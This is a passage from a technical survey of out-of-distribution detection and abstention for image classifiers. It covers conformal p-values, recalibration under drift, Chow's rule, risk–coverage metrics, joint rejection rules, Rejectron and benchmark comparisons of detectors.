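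The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure remains valid despite the dependence between p-values, because an unusually high or low set of calibration scores pushes them all in the same direction. Bates and colleagues prove that the false discovery rate is at most α times the share of ID inputs in the batch. When OOD inputs are common, the procedure is therefore stricter than necessary, and a correction by John Storey makes it less strict. The correction estimates the share of ID inputs from the number of large p-values, since most of these belong to ID inputs. If 399 of 1,000 p-values exceed 0.5, the estimate is (399 + 1)/500 = 0.8, and the designer can run the procedure at α/0.8. Bates and colleagues prove that this also keeps the false discovery rate within α. Both guarantees hold on average over calibration sets, and neither limits the miss rate.

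### P-values as plausibilities

Cella and Martin (2020), in *Strong validity, consonance, and conformal prediction*, give conformal p-values a more ambitious reading. They consider someone who has seen a series of exchangeable observations and wants to predict the next one. Each possible value y has a conformal p-value p(y), which they interpret as its plausibility. A set of values A is as plausible as its most plausible member:

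Pl(A) = the largest p(y) for any y in A.

A plausibility function built this way is called consonant. Ranking theory, described earlier, has the same structure with the scale reversed, so a low rank of disbelief corresponds to a high plausibility.

In the brightness example, suppose the score is the ID density and the calibration set is unlimited. A brightness of 2 then has a p-value of 0.046, the share of training photographs with a brightness at least 2 away from 0. The claim that the next photograph will have a brightness of 2 or more also has plausibility 0.046, because 2 is the most plausible value in that range. The claim that it will be less than 2 has plausibility 1, because that range includes 0. These plausibilities are upper limits on the true probabilities, which are 0.023 and 0.977, so they can add up to more than 1.

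Cella and Martin want these limits to be reliable for any question about the next observation. They call a method strongly valid if, for every set A and every α, the probability is at most α that the next observation falls in A and the method gives A a plausibility of α or less. The consonant reading has this property. If the next observation y is in A, then p(y) is no higher than Pl(A), so Pl(A) can be α or less only if p(y) is too, which has a probability of at most α.

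They argue that an ordinary probability distribution cannot be strongly valid unless it uses the true distribution, which is unknown. They also show by simulation that even a weaker requirement can fail. When they fitted a flexible Bayesian model to 20 draws from a Cauchy distribution, which produces occasional extreme values, the model's 90% prediction intervals contained the next draw only 73% of the time.

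This gives a detector's "plausibility" a precise but narrow meaning. A plausibility of 0.03 for the airplane concerns what the source of the training data might produce next, without comparing that source with any other. It also depends on the score the detector uses, so another detector could give the same airplane a plausibility of 0.60, and both figures would satisfy the guarantee.

### Cut-offs that go out of date

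Exchangeability fails when familiar inputs change after calibration. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, reports measurements of this effect for a nearest-neighbour detector in 96 settings covering images, text and documents. Cut-offs calibrated on training data for a false alarm rate of 10% produced an average rate of 19.4% on test data, while those calibrated on held-out test data produced a rate of 10.0%. Balachandran attributes the difference to drift between the training and test data, but part of it may come from using training data both to build the detector and to calibrate it.

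The obvious remedy, recomputing the quantile on recent traffic, can set the cut-off too low, because the traffic has no labels and any OOD inputs in it are treated as familiar. Suppose 10% of the traffic is OOD and every OOD input scores below every ID input. The 5% quantile of the traffic is then the median OOD score. The detector raises no false alarms, but it accepts half of the OOD inputs even though the score separates the two groups perfectly.

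Balachandran calls a related failure "self-poisoning". It occurs in detectors that update a bank of stored examples rather than a cut-off. One such detector stores inputs it has classified as OOD and treats new inputs as suspicious if they resemble those in the bank. It adds a fixed share of each batch to the bank, choosing the inputs that look most suspicious, so if a batch contains no OOD inputs, it adds ID inputs. Similar ID inputs then look more suspicious, and the detector becomes more likely to add them too.

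Let ρ be the share of the bank that is really ID. Balachandran found that the share of wrong additions was approximately a + bρ, where a covers mistakes that happen whatever is in the bank and b measures how strongly earlier mistakes cause new ones. If b is less than 1, ρ settles at the smaller of a/(1 − b) and 1. If b is 1 or more, the bank eventually fills with ID inputs. The last column of the table applies the formula to his estimates.

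| OOD share of traffic | a | b | Wrong share of the bank in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 5% | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

The bank is worst when OOD inputs are rarest, as they usually are in deployment. Feedback contributes little in that case, since b is only 0.03. The rule fills the bank with ID inputs because it must add something and almost no OOD inputs are available, so "self-poisoning" describes the middle rows better than the first.

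When OOD inputs came in bursts and made up at most 10% of the traffic, this design's AUROC was on average 0.163 lower than that of the same detector without updates. The drop was 0.114 when Balachandran repeated the tests with new random seeds. The reverse design, which stores inputs that look ID and can mistakenly store OOD inputs among them, lost only 0.026.

His remedy compares each candidate for the bank with a fixed set of ID examples and never with the bank itself, so earlier mistakes cannot cause later ones. In 4,800 runs, wrong entries never made up more than 11.1% of the bank. But the clean bank was of little use. The detector, which split its false alarm allowance between the original score and the bank, caught a median of 11 percentage points fewer OOD inputs than one that used the whole allowance on the original score.

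Balachandran corrects the quantile instead of trying to remove OOD inputs from the traffic. Let π be the share of traffic that is OOD. If the detector flags a share f of all traffic, the false alarm rate is at most f/(1 − π), which it reaches if every flagged input is ID. Setting f to α(1 − π) therefore keeps the rate within α. With α = 0.05 and π = 0.1, the detector may flag 4.5% of the traffic. The designer does not know π and has to use an upper limit, set by policy or estimated by Storey's method. Storey's estimate can be too low if many OOD inputs have ordinary-looking scores and there is not enough drift to compensate.

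Balachandran tested the estimated version, with α = 0.10, in 1,695 runs where drift had clearly raised the false alarm rate. Its false alarm rate averaged 4.2% and was at most 7.5%. In the median run, it caught 67% as many OOD inputs as a detector whose cut-off was calibrated on held-out test data. The method is cautious by design, because it aims to flag at most a share α of the traffic. In the example with 10% OOD inputs and a 4.5% limit, it could catch at most 45% of them, however easy they were to recognise.

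### A limit on recalibrating without labels

Balachandran also proves that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. The proof compares two situations. In the first, there are no OOD inputs, but the ID inputs have drifted so that more of them get low scores. In the second, the ID inputs have not changed, but a share π of the traffic is OOD, with scores distributed exactly like the lowest α of the original ID scores. The drift is chosen so that the traffic's scores have the same distribution in both situations.

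Take α = 0.05 and π = 0.1, and call the scores below the original 5% cut-off "low". In the second situation, all the OOD inputs have low scores, and so do 5% of the ID inputs. Low scores therefore make up 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 14.5% of the traffic, and the same is true in the first situation, where all of them belong to ID inputs. To keep false alarms to 5% there, the detector can flag only 5 of those 14.5 percentage points. A procedure that sees only the original calibration scores and the new unlabelled ones has no way to tell the situations apart, so it must behave the same way in the second. There it catches at most 5/14.5, or about 34%, of the OOD inputs. The general limit is

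α / (π + α(1 − π)).

This limits the share of OOD inputs that any procedure without labels can catch in the second situation if it would keep false alarms within α in the first. It does not predict average performance. If the OOD inputs score far below where any plausible drift would put the ID inputs, a procedure can catch more of them and still keep false alarms within α. The limit is also looser when OOD inputs are rare, at 84% for π = 0.01.

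With labels, the designer could keep the original cut-off in the second situation and catch every OOD input at a false alarm rate of 5%. The argument also applies only to procedures that work from scores alone. A procedure that uses the images themselves might distinguish a dirty lens from new subjects, unless the OOD images match the drifted ID images in everything it can observe.

### Verdicts that depend on the reference set

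Even with a fixed cut-off, a detector might have reached a different verdict with different training examples. Lee and Kang measured this for a detector that scores an input by its distance to the nearest class mean, plus a penalty if the input is unusually close to the mean of all the data. The detector estimates these means from a reference set of examples. Lee and Kang made 200 new versions of this set by sampling each class with replacement. An input's verdict instability, T, is the standard deviation of its score across these versions.

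They derived an approximation that needs no resampling:

T ≈ √(σ(u)²/n_c + λ² Var[penalty]).

Here u is the direction from the nearest class mean to the input, σ(u) is the standard deviation of that class's examples in that direction, n_c is the number of examples in the class, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The first term is the standard error of the class mean along u. Only error in this direction matters, because a small sideways shift in the mean barely changes its distance from the input.

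Suppose the penalty is inactive and σ(u) is 2. With 400 reference examples in the class, T is 0.1, and with 100 it is 0.2. If s is the score, t the cut-off and Φ the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, the probability that a new reference set would reverse the verdict is approximately

Φ(−|s − t|/T).

For an input 0.15 away from the cut-off, this is 7% when T is 0.1 and 23% when T is 0.2. The formula assumes the cut-off stays fixed, although a designer with new data would probably recalculate it too.

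The approximation explained between 82% and 97% of the variation in measured instability across the main tests. Class size mattered most in a set of skin-lesion images whose classes had between 80 and 4,693 examples. Replacing each class's count with the average in that set reduced the explained share from 92% to 28%.

Lee and Kang then compared instability with 11 standard scores on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For nine of them, inputs that looked more suspicious tended to have more stable verdicts (the nine included the maximum probability, the energy score, the Mahalanobis score and ViM). The two exceptions measure how spread out the data are around the input. The nine probably show this pattern because far OOD inputs lie mostly in low-variance directions, where σ(u) is small, a tendency that also favours ViM.

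This is a problem only if you treat a low plausibility score as a sign that the verdict is unstable. A plainly OOD input ought to have a stable verdict. The comparison is also indirect, because T always refers to Lee and Kang's distance detector. They did not measure how much the energy score or the other ten scores would change under resampling.

The same restriction applies to their finding that abstaining based on such scores can be "worse than random". They pooled ID and OOD inputs, removed the most suspicious ones, from none up to half of the pool, and recorded the average T of the remaining inputs. Random removal leaves this average unchanged. Removal by the Mahalanobis score gave a result 3.9% higher than random removal on CIFAR-100, 3.2% higher on ImageNet and 13.1% higher on the skin lesions. With the energy score, the result was 2.0% higher on CIFAR-100 and 3.0% higher on ImageNet,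 but 14.3% lower on the skin lesions.

The test therefore measured the average instability of the retained inputs, not wrong labels, missed OOD inputs or verdicts that actually changed. When Lee and Kang repeated the test with the classifier's mistakes on ID inputs as the outcome, the order of the scores was almost reversed. On CIFAR-100, the maximum probability gave an error measure of 0.019, random removal gave 0.059, and the score that had been best at retaining stable verdicts gave 0.076.

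## Deciding when to abstain

A cut-off on a plausibility score controls how often a system rejects familiar inputs, but not whether rejecting them is worthwhile. A classifier can label an odd photograph correctly and still get an ordinary one wrong. A designer who cares about wrong answers therefore has to weigh the possible harm from answering against the possible harm from abstaining.

### Chow's rule

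The basic rule goes back to Chi-Keung Chow, who worked on character recognition in the 1950s. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a correct answer costs nothing and abstaining costs c. If the classifier's chosen label has a probability p_max of being correct, answering costs 1 − p_max on average. Abstaining is therefore cheaper when

1 − p_max > c.

The decision on one input does not affect the loss on any other, so following the rule on every input also gives the lowest total loss. If the loss from passing an image to a person is a fifth of the loss from a mistake, c is 0.2 and the system should abstain whenever p_max is below 0.80. With two classes, p_max is never below 0.5, so if c is 0.5 or more the system should always answer.

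When some mistakes are worse than others, the conditional risk R(x) replaces 1 − p_max. It is the average loss from the classifier's answer to input x, given the probabilities of the possible labels. Suppose that missing a tumour has a loss of 10, a false diagnosis has a loss of 1, and a scan has a 10% chance of showing a tumour. Answering "healthy" has a risk of 0.1 × 10 = 1, and answering "tumour" has a risk of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. "Tumour" is the better answer, but the system should abstain if a doctor's review has a loss below 0.9.

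A designer may prefer to set a minimum share of inputs that the classifier must answer, or a maximum risk, instead of a penalty for abstaining. Paplhám and colleagues note that the best strategy is still to abstain when the conditional risk exceeds a cut-off.

Chow's rule requires the true label probabilities, but in practice people use the classifier's confidence instead. This is reasonable for in-distribution inputs if the classifier is well calibrated. It fails for the airplane that the classifier labels a dog with 0.95 probability, because a classifier following the rule would answer instead of abstaining.

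### Risk and coverage

Researchers call abstaining to avoid mistakes "selective classification". Coverage is the share of inputs the system answers, and selective risk is its average loss on those inputs, which is the error rate if all mistakes count equally. As the confidence cut-off rises, coverage falls, and selective risk should fall too if the least confident answers are most often wrong. The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. The area under it, the AURC, is the average selective risk over all coverages, so lower is better.

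Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that the AURC gives far too much weight to a few confident mistakes. The table shows three invented systems that each classify ten images. The AUROC here is the probability that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one.

| System | Confidence ranks of the wrong answers | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
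|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st and 10th | 80% | 0.50 | 0.303 | 0.100 |
| B | 5th and 6th | 80% | 0.50 | 0.149 | 0.100 |
| C | 4th, 5th and 6th | 70% | 0.43 | 0.259 | 0.165 |

System A's most confident answer is wrong, so its selective risk is 1/1 when it answers one image, 1/2 when it answers two, and so on down to 1/9, before rising to 2/10 when it answers all ten. The average of these ten values is its AURC, 0.303. System C makes more mistakes and ranks its answers less well, but it has a lower AURC because its three most confident answers are correct.

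Traub and colleagues replace selective risk with "generalised risk", which divides the number of wrong answers by the number of all inputs, including those on which the system abstains. System A's generalised risk is 1/10 until it answers the last image, when it becomes 2/10. The area under this curve is the AUGRC. With accuracy a and equal costs for all mistakes, it equals

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)².

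Improving either the accuracy or the ordering lowers the AUGRC, but the AURC can get worse even when both improve. The AUGRC is also easy to interpret because it is the share of all inputs that the system answers wrongly, averaged over coverages.

Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six datasets, and on five of them the top three changed when they switched from AURC to AUGRC. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, the system with lower accuracy and a worse ordering had the better AURC. A handful of very confident mistakes, out of 446, dominated the other system's AURC. The images behind those few mistakes were ambiguous or mislabeled, so AURC may partly measure label errors.

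Selective risk is still the right measure for someone who has received an answer and wants to know how likely it is to be wrong. Traub and colleagues recommend selective risk for a deployed system with a fixed cut-off, and the AUGRC for comparing methods across all cut-offs.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

A perfect OOD detector would still miss every error the classifier makes on in-distribution inputs. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that a safety monitor should be judged by whether it catches the classifier's errors, and that OOD detection is only a proxy for catching them.

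The proxy can lead a detector to reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. In one of their examples, a classifier with 93.7% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images still reached 80.4% after they doubled the images' brightness. A detector that flagged all the brightened images would discard about four correct answers for each mistake it prevented. On the unaltered images, a detector that accepted every in-distribution input would let through all of the classifier's errors, which make up 6.3% of its answers.

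Guérin and colleagues measured the mismatch on 27 OOD datasets, using two networks for each. A third of the datasets contained new classes, a third contained familiar classes with blur, pixelation or altered brightness, and a third contained images altered to fool the classifier. The researchers simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the true source of each image. Even with new classes, where every answer to an OOD image is wrong, this detector caught less than 93% of the errors in the median test. It did worse on the other kinds of shift, where it also rejected many correct answers.

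The 93% depends heavily on the mix of inputs. Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate on ID images and the OOD images all come from new classes, so it misclassifies every one. In a test with 10,000 images of each kind, a perfect OOD detector catches 10,000 of 11,000 errors, or 91%. If only 100 of 10,000 images are OOD, it catches 100 of 1,090, or 9%. When OOD inputs are rare in deployment, most errors will be on ID inputs unless the classifier is extremely accurate.

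Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors, including the maximum probability, the energy score and the Mahalanobis score. The results depended on whether the goal was to detect OOD inputs or errors. A monitor called Outside-the-Box, which accepts an input if its feature vector lies within boxes drawn around the training features, caught the largest share of errors but not the largest share of OOD inputs.

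When the goal is to detect errors, it can help to fit the monitor only to training images that the classifier gets right. The classifier usually still gets a few training images wrong after training, and their feature vectors are often outliers that stretch the monitor's boxes. When Guérin and colleagues left these images out, Outside-the-Box caught an average of 77% of errors instead of 75%, and the share of its flags that were correct barely changed.

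Even with their recommendation, a test of error detection must include some OOD inputs, and the result depends on which ones the tester chooses and how many.

### Rejecting both kinds of input

A system can aim to abstain on both likely mistakes and OOD inputs. Xia and Bouganis (2022) formulated this joint problem in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, and later work derived its best solution.

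Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, require the system to answer at least a share t of ID inputs. Subject to that, it should minimise

(1 − α) × selective risk on ID inputs + α × miss rate,

where α sets the importance of rejecting OOD inputs. The best rule follows from the kind of swapping argument that Neyman and Pearson used. Let p_ID and p_OOD be the two densities, and suppose the system answers exactly a share t of ID inputs. Accepting the inputs in a small region around x then adds (1 − α) · p_ID(x)R(x)/t to the first term and α · p_OOD(x) to the second. It also contributes p_ID(x) towards the required share. The system should accept the regions where this contribution comes at the lowest price. Dividing the added cost by p_ID(x), then multiplying by t/(1 − α), gives the score

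R(x) + w · g(x), with w = αt/(1 − α),

where g(x) = p_OOD(x)/p_ID(x) is the reciprocal of the likelihood ratio used earlier. The system abstains when the score is above a cut-off. (If α = 1, only g matters.)

For example, suppose input A is an ambiguous picture of a familiar animal, with a risk of 0.4 and a density ratio of 0.1. Input B looks unfamiliar and has a density ratio of 2, but its risk is only 0.05 if it is in-distribution.

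| Weight w | Score of A | Score of B | Rejected first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.05 | A |
| 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.25 | A |
| 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.41 | A |
| 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.55 | B |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.05 | B |

The order changes when w passes 0.35/1.9, or about 0.184, so no single ranking of inputs is best for every value of w. The order can change even when α is fixed. With α = 0.2, a system that must answer 90% of ID inputs has w = 0.225 and rejects B first. If it only has to answer half of them, w is 0.125 and it rejects A first.

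Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, reached the same kind of rule by assigning costs directly. Let c_in be the cost of rejecting an ID input and c_out the cost of accepting an OOD one, with 1 − c_in − c_out as the cost of a mistake on an ID input. The system should abstain when

(1 − c_in − c_out)(1 − p_max) + c_out · g(x) > c_in.

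If c_out is zero, this is Chow's rule. If c_in and c_out add up to 1, mistakes on ID inputs carry no penalty and the rule uses only the density ratio, g. Between these cases, the rule sets a confidence cut-off that rises with g. For example, when c_in and c_out are both 0.1, the system needs a confidence of 0.875 if g is 0 and 0.9375 if g is 0.5. At these settings, it always abstains if g is above 1.

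Narasimhan and colleagues also show that confidence alone can rank inputs in the wrong order. Suppose a classifier trained only on cats and dogs will later meet foxes. One image has probabilities of 0.09 for cat, 0.01 for dog and 0.90 for fox, and another has 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Even a perfect classifier trained this way splits all the probability between cat and dog. Its confidence is therefore 0.90 for the first image and 0.67 for the second, so it ranks the probable fox as the safer input to answer.

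Xia and Bouganis had proposed a product instead of a sum. Their method, SIRC, takes a second plausibility score s and ranks inputs by

(1 − p_max) × (1 + e^(−b(s − a))),

with higher values more suspicious. The constants a and b come from the mean and spread of s on ID data. For familiar inputs the second factor is close to 1, which leaves the confidence ranking almost unchanged. But as confidence approaches 100%, the product approaches zero, however strange the input looks. An airplane with a confidence of 0.99 would need a second factor 40 times as large as that of an ambiguous cat with a confidence of 0.60 to rank as more suspicious. The sum has no such restriction.

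### Estimating the density ratio

The optimal rule depends on a density ratio that nobody can compute from ID data alone. Franc and colleagues extend the earlier impossibility results to the joint problem by proving that no algorithm restricted to ID data can solve it for every pair of distributions, unless the algorithm has only one rejection rule to choose from.

Both groups turn to unlabelled inputs from deployment, which mix ID and OOD inputs. An ordinary classifier can learn to tell this traffic from known ID inputs, and its output gives an estimate of m(x), the density of x in the traffic divided by its ID density. If a share π of the traffic is OOD, then m = πg + 1 − π, so

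g = (m − 1 + π)/π.

Suppose π is 0.1 and a certain kind of image is 1.2 times as common in the traffic as among ID inputs, so m is 1.2. Its ratio g is then (1.2 − 0.9)/0.1 = 3. Dividing by π magnifies errors in m, and an estimate of 1.1 instead of 1.2 would have given a g of 2. This makes g hard to estimate when OOD inputs are rare.

The designer must also estimate π. Narasimhan and colleagues estimate it from inputs that could not be OOD, for which g is zero and m equals 1 − π. Franc and colleagues estimate it while fitting the classifier, which works only if the OOD distribution is not itself a mixture that includes the ID distribution.

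Franc and colleagues tested the rules on ImageNet with α = 0.5. The table gives the combined cost, in per cent, averaged over the required shares of ID inputs. SSB-hard, like NINCO, is a set of photographs from other classes. Every rule except the maximum probability uses a ratio estimated from OOD images. "Tuned" means the researchers chose the constants on the test data, which shows the best each formula could do.

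| Rule | SSB-hard | NINCO | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 17.5 | 13.6 | 12.2 |
| Density ratio alone | 14.1 | 14.0 | 11.8 |
| SIRC, usual constants | 13.2 | 10.9 | 10.5 |
| SIRC, tuned | 6.6 | 6.6 | 7.5 |
| Sum, weight from the formula | 6.1 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Sum, tuned | 5.9 | 6.7 | 4.2 |

Using both quantities clearly helps. Tuning SIRC's constants brings it close to the sum on SSB-hard and NINCO, so much of its disadvantage there comes from the usual constants, not from multiplying the two quantities. The sum's practical advantage is that its weight comes from theory.

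The ratio was estimated from OOD images in the same datasets as the test images, which is a large advantage. Estimating it from unlabelled traffic that was half OOD made little difference: the sum's costs were 6.4, 7.4 and 4.4. When Franc and colleagues used no OOD data and instead added the activation-shaping score ASH to the conditional risk, the cost on SSB-hard was 18.7, worse than with the maximum probability alone.

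Narasimhan and colleagues found the same dependence on the OOD score. They tried a version of their rule that needs only ID data and uses the sum of the absolute feature values in place of the density ratio. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, this version beat the maximum probability in all ten comparisons in one set of tests. On ImageNet, it did worse than the maximum probability on all eight OOD datasets. With a ViM-style residual as the score instead, the rule did better than the maximum probability on five of the eight and worse on the other three. The theory gives the best way to combine the true risk with the true density ratio, but a score that is on a different scale or orders inputs badly can make the combination worse than either part.

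### Errors that a better model could avoid

Chow's rule treats all expected errors alike, but some would remain even with a perfect model. If half of all people call a blurred animal a cat and half call it a dog, no classifier can predict their labels reliably, and passing the picture to another person may not help. Paplhám and colleagues therefore split the risk at each input into two parts:

risk = A + E.

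A is the aleatoric part, the risk of the best possible predictor. E is the regret, the extra risk from the model's imperfections, and it measures epistemic uncertainty.

Their main theorem concerns a system that should answer as many inputs as possible while keeping both its average risk below a limit r and its average regret below a limit q. Accepting an input adds to coverage, but it also uses up some of the allowance for risk if its risk is above r, and some of the allowance for regret if E is above q. If the two allowances have prices μ and ν, accepting is worthwhile when

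μ(A + E − r) + ν(E − q) ≤ 1.

Collecting the terms and rescaling gives a cut-off on

(1 − λ)A + λE, with λ = (μ + ν)/(2μ + ν),

which always lies between ½ and 1. At ½ the two parts count equally, as in selective classification, and at 1 only the regret matters. The theorem assumes that this sum has a continuous distribution over the inputs, so that ties do not affect the cut-off.

Suppose an ambiguous photograph has A = 0.40 and E = 0, and a clear photograph that the model handles poorly has A = 0.05 and E = 0.25. Selective classification rejects the ambiguous photograph first because its total risk is 0.40, compared with 0.30 for the clear one. If λ is above about 0.58, the system rejects the clear photograph first.

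Ordinary datasets have one label per image, which is not enough to calculate the regret, so Paplhám and colleagues used images that many people had labelled and treated the spread of their answers as the true label probabilities. The fourteen methods they compared included ensembles and Laplace approximations. The next table compares the correlations with OOD detection with those for two other tasks. Active learning means choosing which inputs to label next.

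| Images | OOD detection, near and far | Active learning | Selective classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, about fifty labels each | 0.18 and 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| Five collections, such as animals and trees (median) | 0.21 | −0.06 | 0.81 |
| Faces labelled by apparent age | 0.64 and 0.47 | −0.08 | 0.92 |

The five collections show a weak link with OOD detection, much as CIFAR-10 does. Active learning needs yet another quantity, one that measures how much a new label would improve the model across many inputs. Regret measures how badly the current model does at a single input, so an image can have high regret and still be so unusual that labelling it helps with almost nothing else.

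The close agreement with selective classification is partly due to the data. On CIFAR-10, regret made up 69% of the risk, and ranking the images by regret gave almost the same order as ranking them by risk. On one collection of tree images, training on the full spread of human answers reduced regret to 23% of the risk, and the agreement between the two rankings fell to 0.25.

Current methods also gain little from estimating A and E separately. Paplhám and colleagues measured how far each method fell short of the best trade-offs between coverage, risk and regret, on a scale from 0 (optimal) to 1 (random). On the two collections where separate estimates had the most room to help, the best weighted sum reduced the median method's gap by only 4% and 9% compared with its best single estimate, leaving gaps of 0.40 and 0.28. These figures depend on how well a limited number of human labels represents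 the true probabilities.

### Guarantees under arbitrary shift

The joint rule is best for a particular OOD distribution. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) instead asked in *Beyond Perturbations* what a system can guarantee for any test inputs, even those chosen by an adversary who knows the classifier.

They assume that every input has a correct label, and that the labelling rule stays the same between training and testing and belongs to a known class of classifiers with VC dimension d. The system trains on n labelled examples and then receives n unlabelled test inputs before it decides where to abstain. The test inputs are essential because if the classifier mislabels even one ordinary-looking input, an adversary can fill the whole test with copies of it, and no cut-off fixed in advance would detect this.

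A one-dimensional case shows how unlabelled test inputs help. Suppose each input is a single number, the positive inputs fill one unknown interval, and every training example is negative. The interval must lie in a gap between neighbouring training examples, or beyond the outermost ones. A cluster of test inputs in one gap is therefore suspicious, even if each input may look normal by itself. The system can abstain on the test inputs in every gap that contains more than k of them and answer "negative" everywhere else. It will make at most k mistakes, because the positive interval fits inside one gap.

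The general algorithm, Rejectron, works in rounds. It first trains an ordinary classifier h. It then searches for another classifier in the class that agrees with h on all training examples but disagrees with it on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs. If it finds one, it rejects every input on which the two disagree and repeats the search using the remaining inputs. It stops when no such classifier exists. Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds.

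The correct labelling rule is a candidate in every search, because it agrees with h on the training examples. As long as more than a share ε of the test inputs are both unrejected and mislabelled by h, the search will find the correct rule or another suitable candidate, and the algorithm will continue. Rejectron also never rejects a training example, so given enough training examples, it will rarely reject a new input from the same distribution.

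The guarantee limits two rates: the share of new test inputs that the system answers wrongly, and the share of ID inputs that it rejects. With probability at least 1 − δ, the first is at most 2ε and the second at most ε, where

ε = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

The share of test inputs that the system rejects can have no comparable limit, because the system may have to reject all of them if they are all unlike the training data. This share exceeds the rejection rate for ID inputs by at most the total variation distance between the test and ID distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

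The guarantee requires a lot of data. With d = 10, δ = 0.05 and 100,000 examples of each kind, ε is about 0.10, so the system may answer 20% of test inputs wrongly and reject 10% of ID inputs. If d were one million, the same ε would take about 20 billion examples of each kind. Ignoring logarithms, halving ε takes four times as much data, compared with twice as much in ordinary learning without a shift. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes of classifier no algorithm can avoid this slower rate.

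Like generalised risk, the limit on wrong answers is a share of all test inputs. A system that answers 4% of the test inputs and gets half of those wrong has a rate of 2%, even though its answers are no better than coin flips. The guarantee is also weaker when no classifier in the class is perfect. If the best one has an error rate of η in both training and testing, the two rates cannot both be much smaller than √η, which is 10% when η is 1%.

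The assumption about labels rules out showing an airplane to a classifier that can only answer "cat" or "dog", since neither answer is correct, but it allows the airplane if the question is "Is this a dog?". A variant called URejectron doesn't use labels. It searches for pairs of classifiers that agree on the training inputs but disagree on many test inputs, so it can work alongside any classifier, but it may reject more inputs than necessary. Goldwasser and colleagues trained on lower-case handwritten letters and tested on a mixture of lower and upper case. The simplest version of URejectron rejected mostly capitals.

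The method has to wait for a batch of test inputs, so it can't be used in a car that must react at once. It could suit a filter for offensive images that reviews each day's uploads and sends those it abstains on to a person. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against using it where the training data leave out some groups of people. Their example is software that infers gender from photographs and does badly on dark-skinned faces, probably because its training images mostly showed light-skinned ones. Abstaining would mainly deny service to the people missing from the data. Goldwasser and colleagues recommend collecting more varied photographs or, in some cases, not using machine learning at all.

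## How the detectors compare in tests

Most of the results so far come from papers that introduced a detector and compared it with a few others. In larger studies that run many detectors on the same networks and images, no family of scores is best everywhere, and the detectors' ranking can depend on test details that have little to do with the scores.

### A standard test

*OpenOOD v1.5* tests detectors in the usual way. It runs a trained classifier with fixed weights, such as a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, on ImageNet photographs it did not see in training and on photographs from several OOD datasets. For ImageNet, the near OOD datasets are SSB-hard and NINCO. The far ones are textures, iNaturalist's plants and animals, and OpenImage-O, a general collection. Each detector scores every image, and the benchmark reports the detector's AUROC and FPR95 on each OOD dataset.

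Some detectors use statistics, such as class means, which the tester computes from the training images. Other detectors have settings, such as the number of neighbours in the nearest-neighbour score, which the tester chooses using a validation set of both ID and OOD images.

Gerhard Krumpl and colleagues used this framework for *One Model, Many Behaviors*, the comparison mentioned earlier of 21 detectors on 56 versions of a ResNet-50. The versions were all trained on ImageNet, but with different methods. The researchers added handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and simple synthetic images to the OOD datasets. For each version, they ranked the detectors from 1 to 21 by AUROC, then averaged each detector's ranks.

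SCALE, an activation-shaping method, came first with an average rank of 5.2. GRAM, which uses statistics of features from early and late layers, came second with 6.5, though their uncertainty ranges overlap slightly. Several other scores that combine features with logits also did well, while the maximum probability was among the lower-ranked scores. Even SCALE typically finished a few places below the best detector for a given version of the network.

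### Which familiar images count

A detector's result depends partly on the ID images that the classifier gets wrong. Krumpl and colleagues computed the AUROC separately for ID images that the classifier labelled correctly and for those it labelled incorrectly. The first three columns of the table give averages over all the networks and types of OOD input. The last column combines the second and third for a classifier that is right 75% of the time.

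| Score | Correct vs. wrong answers, ID only | Correctly labelled ID vs. OOD | Mislabelled ID vs. OOD | All ID vs. OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 0.848 | 0.907 | 0.677 | 0.850 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.632 | 0.891 | 0.840 | 0.878 |
| GRAM | 0.500 | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.897 |

Of the three detectors, maximum probability performs best when the test excludes ID images that the classifier mislabels, and worst when it includes them. A user who wants to know where an image came from should include every ID image. Leaving out the mislabelled ones is also defensible, because a user who wants to avoid wrong answers may want them flagged. GRAM is no better than chance at finding them.

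Claudio Claros-Olivares and Austin Brockmeier left the mislabelled images out of their OOD tests in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, and tested how well the scores detected ID mistakes separately. They trained VGG-13, an older convolutional network, from scratch and fine-tuned a pre-trained vision transformer. The ID datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with broader classes, and TinyImageNet. They measured performance by AURC and AUGRC, the areas under the two risk–coverage curves, and reported groups of scores that were not statistically distinguishable from the best.

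| Test | Leading scores on the convolutional network | Leading scores on the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes on ID images | Maximum probability, generalised entropy | Maximum probability, generalised entropy and similar scores |
| Near OOD | Energy, maximum logit, NNGuide | GradNorm, kernel PCA error |
| Mid and far OOD | fDBD, class-typical matching, NNGuide | GradNorm, kernel PCA error |

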